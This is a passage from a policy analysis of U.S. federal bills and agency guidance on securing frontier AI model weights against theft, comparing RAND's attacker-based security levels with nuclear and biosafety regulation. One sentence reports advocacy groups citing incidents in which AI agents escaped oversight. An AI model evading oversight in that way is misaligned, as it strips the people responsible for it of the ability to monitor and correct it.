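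Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal does seem weaker than the Act on weight security, mainly because none of its reported terms lets an official set a minimum.

### Narrower bills, an outright ban and an earlier attempt

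H.R. 9363 is meant to identify and reduce AI risks, improve coordination between government and industry, and promote secure and trustworthy AI, according to the summary in the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. The summary does not mention model weights or any duty on developers, although the bill sounds as if it would regulate security directly. The bill's aims resemble the work CAISI already does through voluntary agreements.

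The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report the theft of model weights. The government would learn about thefts that companies now have good commercial reasons to keep quiet, and over time the reports might show which attackers succeed and how. Like the 2023 reporting duty, the act would not require developers to improve their security.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, deals almost entirely with which models may exist. It would permanently prohibit systems that outperform humans at most intellectual tasks or could destroy humanity, and pause work on some less advanced models. A new cabinet department would set safety requirements and approve models before companies could build or release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some violators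 could face up to 20 years in prison.

The department could make good security a condition of approval, but the reported terms don't specify any security requirements. A ban would also limit the damage from theft by preventing companies from training new models that could be stolen, though existing models would still need protection.

In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced an earlier Senate bill with mandatory safeguards, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most powerful models and required their developers to take precautions against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse. In April 2024, Romney and three other senators had released an outline that also called for cybersecurity standards to keep models from being leaked or stolen. The bill expired about two weeks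 after it was introduced, when that Congress ended and Romney retired. The FRONTIER Act would also put an overseer for frontier developers in the Commerce Department, but it would rely much more on private auditors.

### Hazard levels modeled on nuclear and biological safety

The proposal that comes closest to graded protection for every frontier developer is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 plan that names no author and is not a bill. It proposes a federal scale of hazard levels with matching safeguards.

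The levels would cover theft, at least indirectly. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would test whether the safeguards suited each model's risk and protected it "from theft and misuse". The examiners would have full access to facilities and to models still in development. In the earlier example, an examiner could find the research team's copy during training, months before an annual auditor might.

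The proposal models these examiners on the federal supervisors of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories and check production as it happens. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers, government examiners would not depend on the company for fees. But they would be harder to recruit, because AI companies pay far more than the government for the same skills.

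The levels would depend on the hazard and would not specify an attacker to defend against, because they are modeled on nuclear and biological safety schemes. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accidental release could spread, and laboratories choose a biosafety level mainly by how dangerous an organism is and how it infects people. Both schemes mostly address accidents. Unlike the risk of an accident, the risk of theft grows with the value of what is being protected, because spy agencies try harder to steal better AI models.

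Nuclear regulation also has a rule for deliberate attacks. American power plants must be able to defend against the attackers described in an official "design basis threat", which covers their numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders. The November proposal doesn't mention this rule, but agencies could use the hazard scale to decide which models need the most protection, and a similar description of the likely thieves to decide how strong that protection must be.

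For military and intelligence uses, the proposal would also require documented risk assessments, independent tests and reports to the government about significant security incidents. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability. Like section 1513, these terms would apply to a developer only through its defense work.

### The case for binding rules and the case against

Supporters of a statute argue that companies can't be trusted to set their own rules. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government and for compulsory independent audits. The groups cite whistleblowers' accounts and incidents in which AI agents escaped oversight as evidence that voluntary commitments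 fall short.

The letter doesn't mention stolen weights, but its argument applies to them at least as well. Customers may notice when a model misbehaves, but neither they nor investors can easily tell how well a company protects its weights.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and suggests a law that would make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. The case for such a law doesn't depend on theft having already happened. The proposal is simple and would give developers a strong incentive, but Congress or an agency would have to decide what counts as fixed. A rule that required protection against China's best hackers would amount to SL5, which RAND's experts thought no developer could reach in 2024, so taken literally the rule could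 stop frontier training altogether.

The main objection to binding rules is that heavy requirements could slow American companies and help foreign competitors. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", CNA reported. This objection is weaker against security rules than against most other regulation, because the theft of a model also erodes American companies' lead. It still has some force, because isolating a training cluster takes money and researchers' time every day, while the theft it prevents may never happen.

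People who want a federal law disagree most sharply about whether it should override state laws. The advocacy groups want Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the terms reported from the Senate would all override some state laws. Companies have good reason to prefer one rule to several, and the largest developers would probably apply the strictest state's security standard everywhere anyway. But if Congress overrode state laws and the Under Secretary then wrote weak requirements, states could not easily make up for them.

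The Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a possible middle ground between companies assessing themselves and direct government review. This approach could make a law easier to pass, since the government wouldn't have to hire hundreds of specialists. How well it would protect model weights depends heavily on the minimum requirements. A private verifier can test a company's defenses, but it knows less than the NSA about how foreign intelligence services break in.

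### What survives into the new Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders intends to do so, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

According to Wiblin, Democrats will then have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks getting 60 votes in the Senate is probably achievable, but overriding a veto would be very hard without weakening the rules.

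Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a special committee on AI and strong requirements for outside evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, opposed taking AI away from existing committees but hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

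Congress could also put a security requirement in a bill it has to pass, such as the annual defense act, which is how the NSA's duty to write guidance on theft became law. A president is less likely to veto the whole act over one provision. But the requirement may lose detail in the process, as the NSA provision did.

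## Why federal policy has not adopted attacker-based security levels

RAND published its five security levels in 2024. Since then, agencies could have written something similar into guidance, contracts or export conditions without a new statute. The table applies the four questions posed at the start to the measures that presidents, agencies and Congress have produced since 2023.

| Measure | Does it reach a developer's own weights? | Whom does it bind? | Does it set several levels? | Does an attacker define each level? |
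|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's reporting duty (2023) and export rule (2025), neither still in force | Reporting duty: yes. Export rule: only copies that went abroad or to foreign nationals | Developers above a computing threshold; exporters and some data centers | No; the export tiers depended on the country | No |
| NSA guidance (2024) | Only copies that another organization runs | Nobody | No | No |
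| NIST's SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1 | Yes | Nobody | No; the developer matches protection to risk | No; the developer picks the attackers |
| NIST's AI overlays | The unwritten developer overlay would | No private developer | Only in the existing baselines, which depend on harm | No |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | No; its standard is for government data centers | Nobody | No | It names one attacker, for one target |
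| Section 6601 (2025) | It could, but doesn't mention weights | The NSA | No | It names nation-states but has no levels |
| Section 1513 (2025) | Probably, if the Pentagon acquires the model | The Pentagon now, contractors once rules exist | Yes, it orders at least two | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Not in the published text | No developer | No; it has one threshold | No |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Yes | Large developers, if enacted | No; duties grow with company size | No, though an official might add one |

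No federal measure sets several levels of protection for a private developer's own weights and defines each one by the attacker it must withstand. Section 1513 does tell the Pentagon to make its requirements stricter where a theft would do more damage, and the Action Plan and section 6601 both name nation-states as the attacker.

### One developer's duties in December 2026

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that it plans to release in the spring, and it stores the weights on its own cluster. Its only Pentagon contract is to adapt an older model to sensitive but unclassified military documents, and the NSA's director has not designated any of its models under the June order.

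The contract comes closest to requiring protection for the new weights. Defense contracts of this kind normally include DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause that Mitch and colleagues describe as meant to safeguard "covered defense information on nonfederal systems". The clause covers the military documents, but normally not a model that the company trained with its own money and data. If the weights were on the same protected network as the documents, they would benefit from its security, but the company could move them to a weaker system without breaching the clause.

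No other federal measure in the table would require the company to protect these weights. The Pentagon has published no rules under section 1513, and future rules would probably not cover a model it hasn't bought. The June order and the advice from NIST and the NSA are voluntary. The Commerce Department could send the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but that letter reportedly set no rules for storing weights. If S. 5601, the Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers, became law, it might require the company to describe its defenses.

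General law adds some indirect pressure. A company can sue over stolen trade secrets only if it took reasonable steps to keep them secret, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security. A developer can satisfy both by taking modest precautions and promising little. California's SB 53 imposes the most direct duty. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework covering the security of unreleased weights, but lets each developer decide how strong that security should be.

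So unless its contract contains special terms, this company has no federal duty aimed at protecting its newest weights.

### Missing authority and resistance to licensing

The most obvious explanation is that no agency has general authority over private developers' security. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds a similar gap for data centers, which lack the critical infrastructure designation that triggers federal security standards. As a result, no agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to the industry or leading the response to an attack. The paper is mostly about keeping data centers running, but the gap also matters for protecting model weights, which are stored in the same facilities.

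Agencies' lack of legal authority explains why security levels aren't binding, but not why no agency has published voluntary ones, which NIST could do without new powers. When Commerce did have authority, over model weights stored abroad, it wrote one fixed set of conditions for every controlled model.

Presidents of both parties have also avoided licensing the release of models in the United States. President Biden's order asked only for reports, and President Trump's order disclaims licensing. Trump's stated worry about slowing innovation is a reason to avoid licenses, but not necessarily security levels, because the government could require developers to protect model weights without requiring a license to release a model.

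Some members of Congress have since become more willing to control releases. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, or up to 60 with an extension. In a system close to licensing, they could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its own deadline. The reviews would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but none of the reported terms sets a standard for protecting model weights.

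The FRONTIER Act may be moving in a similar direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Representative Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, but not security levels. Opposition to licensing therefore can't fully explain why federal policy lacks such levels, since even lawmakers who want strong powers over developers haven't asked for them.

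Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). This may be part of the reason federal policy has not adopted attacker-based security levels. The committees that write the bill oversee the Pentagon, so they naturally turn to contract conditions, and a short provision is more likely to pass than a detailed one. This is an inference, but it fits what happened to H.R. 3919. Its request that the NSA identify "levels of security" was gone by the time the playbook reached the defense act, apparently without any public explanation.

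The Pentagon also has reasons to go slowly on the graded framework Congress ordered it to write. In its AI strategy, quoted by Kraus, it insists that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a board to remove whatever slows AI down. Kraus thinks the Pentagon and Congress agree more about cybersecurity than about other kinds of AI safety, so this attitude may hinder section 1513 less than other provisions.

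### NIST's methods, secrecy and scarce staff

NIST says it lets developers choose their protections mainly because a detailed common standard would be premature. This probably best explains what NIST published in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't mean that NIST's catalogue of controls is incompatible with attacker-based security levels.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from frontier developers, wrote its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as an overlay on that catalogue. It chose this format because high-security organizations already use the catalogue, can adopt an overlay fairly easily and can see exactly what SL5 would add. The draft also uses RAND's description of the SL5 attacker. NIST could write a similar overlay for SL3 or SL4.

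Congress has not asked for attacker-based security levels. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on October 22, 2026, would have NIST and industry develop voluntary standards for protecting AI models. But MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes that part of the bill as covering distillation. The bill also sets no deadline for writing the standards, only for publishing them once they are written.

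Secrecy is a more speculative explanation. Much of what the government knows about foreign hackers is classified, but no official seems to have given this as a reason for not setting levels. It would be a weak reason, because the government could describe attackers as generally as RAND does without revealing any intelligence source.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when someone has to verify a developer's security. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was talking about testing models, but the problem is at least as serious for testing security. An auditor without a clearance can't know which techniques a foreign intelligence service currently uses, so its assessment would be less reliable at SL4 than at SL3.

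Shortages of staff and money are a better-supported explanation. A lack of resources may be delaying NIST's developer overlay, and older security programs have had similar trouble. Mitch and colleagues report that the investigative staff enforcing federal health privacy rules shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 investigators, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services it hadn't cleared. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warns that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

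A lack of money helps explain why NIST's overlays are late and why nobody inspects developers, since inspecting dozens of facilities would take a large staff. It hardly explains why the guidance that agencies did finish has no levels, because a small team can describe them. RAND's 2024 report did so with six authors.

### Can anyone reach SL4 or SL5?

A government might reasonably avoid requiring a level of security that no company can achieve. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk from the same year, places most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment.

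Later estimates are only a little higher. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates frontier developers' security as broadly equivalent to SL3.

None of these figures is based on published tests, and the 2026 estimate may be generous. The same commentary describes a reported breach that April, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, and misuse of a contractor's access comes close to one.

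The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft identifies several obstacles:

- The weights would stay in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.
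- Current AI chips don't fully protect the weights. Some of the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial chip designs don't account for physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop.
- The draft has five tiers of staff vetting, but the task force doesn't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help.
- Developers need outside data, and nobody can yet reliably detect content that a sophisticated attacker has planted in it.

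Protecting the know-how behind the models looks just as hard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that keeping it from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of those measures might need government support and years of preparation.

All this is a good reason not to require SL5 now, but a weaker reason not to require SL3, which the leading companies may already be close to meeting and which would mostly affect developers that had fallen behind. The long preparation time is also a reason to publish the higher levels early, because a company designing a data center today needs to know which attackers the government will expect it to stop in 2029.

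### Do officials and companies reject levels?

No agency seems to have publicly rejected attacker-based levels. NIST cited RAND's report in AI 800-1 but left the levels out without saying why. It later scheduled talks on an SL5 overlay and on RAND's SL3 standard for its July 2026 workshop on data center security, in the same session as a CAISI official's talk on a framework for data center standards. Guo and Tomlinson describe work on a security framework for the whole data center as ongoing, so it could still include levels.

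IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 specialists, recommends writing a standard in phases, starting with current best practices and building up to protection against sophisticated nation-state attackers.

Companies don't seem opposed to attacker-based security levels in principle. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels, and the SL5 Task Force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, although it adds that this doesn't imply endorsement. But companies disagree about which standards to follow. Mitch and colleagues found at least six standards and guides in use across the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, including RAND's report.

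A more basic disagreement is over whether advanced AI threatens society. Mitch and colleagues quote Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, who called such concerns "preposterously ridiculous". Someone who holds that view has little reason to pay for SL4. The trade group NetChoice objects to outside scrutiny, and told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of a developer's defenses would be very useful to a thief, but the FRONTIER Act's limits on auditors show that the risk can be managed.

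### How nuclear plants prepare for a specified attacker

The federal government already requires some private companies to defend against a specified attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the country, and each operator must be able to defeat an attack described in the commission's "design basis threat".

The published description assumes attackers who are well trained and willing to kill or die. They may come in several groups and from several directions, with automatic weapons and explosives, and an insider may help them. The threat also includes vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The commission withholds the number of attackers and the details of their equipment from the public, but gives operators what they need for planning.

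Each operator then writes a security plan for its own site, and the commission reviews it. Guards, fences and barriers can differ from plant to plant as long as together they stop the attack. At least once every three years, a team of mock attackers tries to reach equipment whose destruction could cause a release of radiation. If the defenders lose, the operator has to correct the weakness. The test is imperfect because operators know the date in advance, but it measures whether the defense works and not just whether the security equipment is there.

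The commission also grades protection by hazard, sorting nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity. Facilities with enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a weapon must defend against thieves, as described in a separate design basis threat. A scheme for AI could likewise use the hazard to determine which attackers a developer must defend against.

Several things made attacker-based security rules possible for nuclear power. It started as a government monopoly, and Congress required licenses when it opened the industry to private companies in 1954, so the regulator existed before the private industry did. The regulator has only a few dozen power plant sites to inspect, and fees from the companies it regulates pay for most of its work. It has also updated its description of the attacker after real attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added vehicle bombs in 1994,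 a year after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, and assumed a stronger attacker after September 11, 2001.

The AI industry developed without a licensing law, and no theft of model weights has yet led to a publicly known disaster. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent showing how a security failure at an AI company could seriously harm society, so policy depends on how lawmakers perceive the risk. The lack of a known disaster may be the most important difference between AI and regulated industries such as electricity, though this too is an inference. Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Before that, the industry had relied on voluntary standards that some companies didn't fully follow.

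The nuclear precedent is also limited, because a rule from the 1960s excuses reactor operators from designing plants to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The rule treats defense against other countries as the government's job. Applied to AI, that principle would make developers responsible for roughly SL3 and leave SL4 and SL5 partly to the government. H.R. 3919 would have asked the NSA to draw a similar line.

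### Pathogens and chemicals

The rules for dangerous pathogens grade protection by hazard alone. Laboratories must register with the government before they can possess certain germs and toxins, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Congress passed the current law in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. Since 2012, the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, have been in a top tier. Laboratories that hold these agents must also assess each person's suitability before giving them access, monitor them afterwards, and place at least three security barriers around the agents.

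The federal select agent rules, which govern dangerous pathogens and toxins, don't specify which attackers a laboratory must be able to stop. They do address insider threats, partly because the FBI concluded that a government scientist had sent the anthrax letters. They also apply to private laboratories that hold these materials, whether or not they sell anything to the government. No comparable federal rule covers an AI developer's model weights.

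Such a scheme can lose its legal force. Federal rules required high-risk chemical plants to meet 18 outcome-based security standards against theft and sabotage, but the legal authority for those rules expired in 2023, and the government has been unable to enforce them since.

### The case against levels

Critics can fairly object that attacker-based levels sound more precise than anyone can make them. A level can be clearly defined as security against ten professionals with $1 million, but no test can prove that such a team would fail. If the team would really succeed 20% of the time, a developer would still have an 80% chance of passing one simulated attack and about a 51% chance of passing three in a row. It would have to pass 14 independent tests before anyone could be 95% confident that the team's true chance of success was below 20%. Elite testing teams are expensive, so few developers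 would run that many tests.

A checklist has the same problem, though less visibly, because completing it does not show how likely a theft is. A developer can learn something definite from even one failed test, and the tests are most useful for finding weaknesses such as the research team's exposed copy. Regulators should treat a level as a planning target backed by evidence and not present it as a guarantee.

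Cost is a serious objection to the upper levels, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could also favor the largest companies. But levels can save money, since a developer with a harmless model could stay at SL1 or SL2. The savings would depend on a good rule for matching models to levels.

Security levels could also become outdated quickly. RAND measures attackers by people, time and money, but AI is changing what a given team can do. Guo and Tomlinson write that it lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes attacks cheaper. If one criminal with a good model can do the work of ten, a system built to stop a gang today may later fail to stop a single amateur. Government is often slow to adjust. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found officials hadn't updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

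The strongest objection seems to be that attackers' capabilities change, but this applies even more to lists of controls, which include no test for when they are no longer sufficient. With attacker-based levels, an agency could update its description of what a criminal gang can do, and developers could retest their security against it. Data centers pose a harder problem because they take years to build, and the threat a data center was designed for may have changed before it opens.

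Finally, companies may appear to meet a security level without meeting it. One developer's claim to be "generally aligned" with RAND's levels is an early example. Payment card companies require merchants to pass security scans, but Mitch and colleagues report that some scanning tools missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. Publishing levels without a way to test them could make the problem worse, because customers and officials would trust the label. The nuclear rules address this by requiring mock attacks supervised by a regulator. A law that set levels for model weights would need to pay for similar tests, and the testers would need security clearances for anything above SL3.
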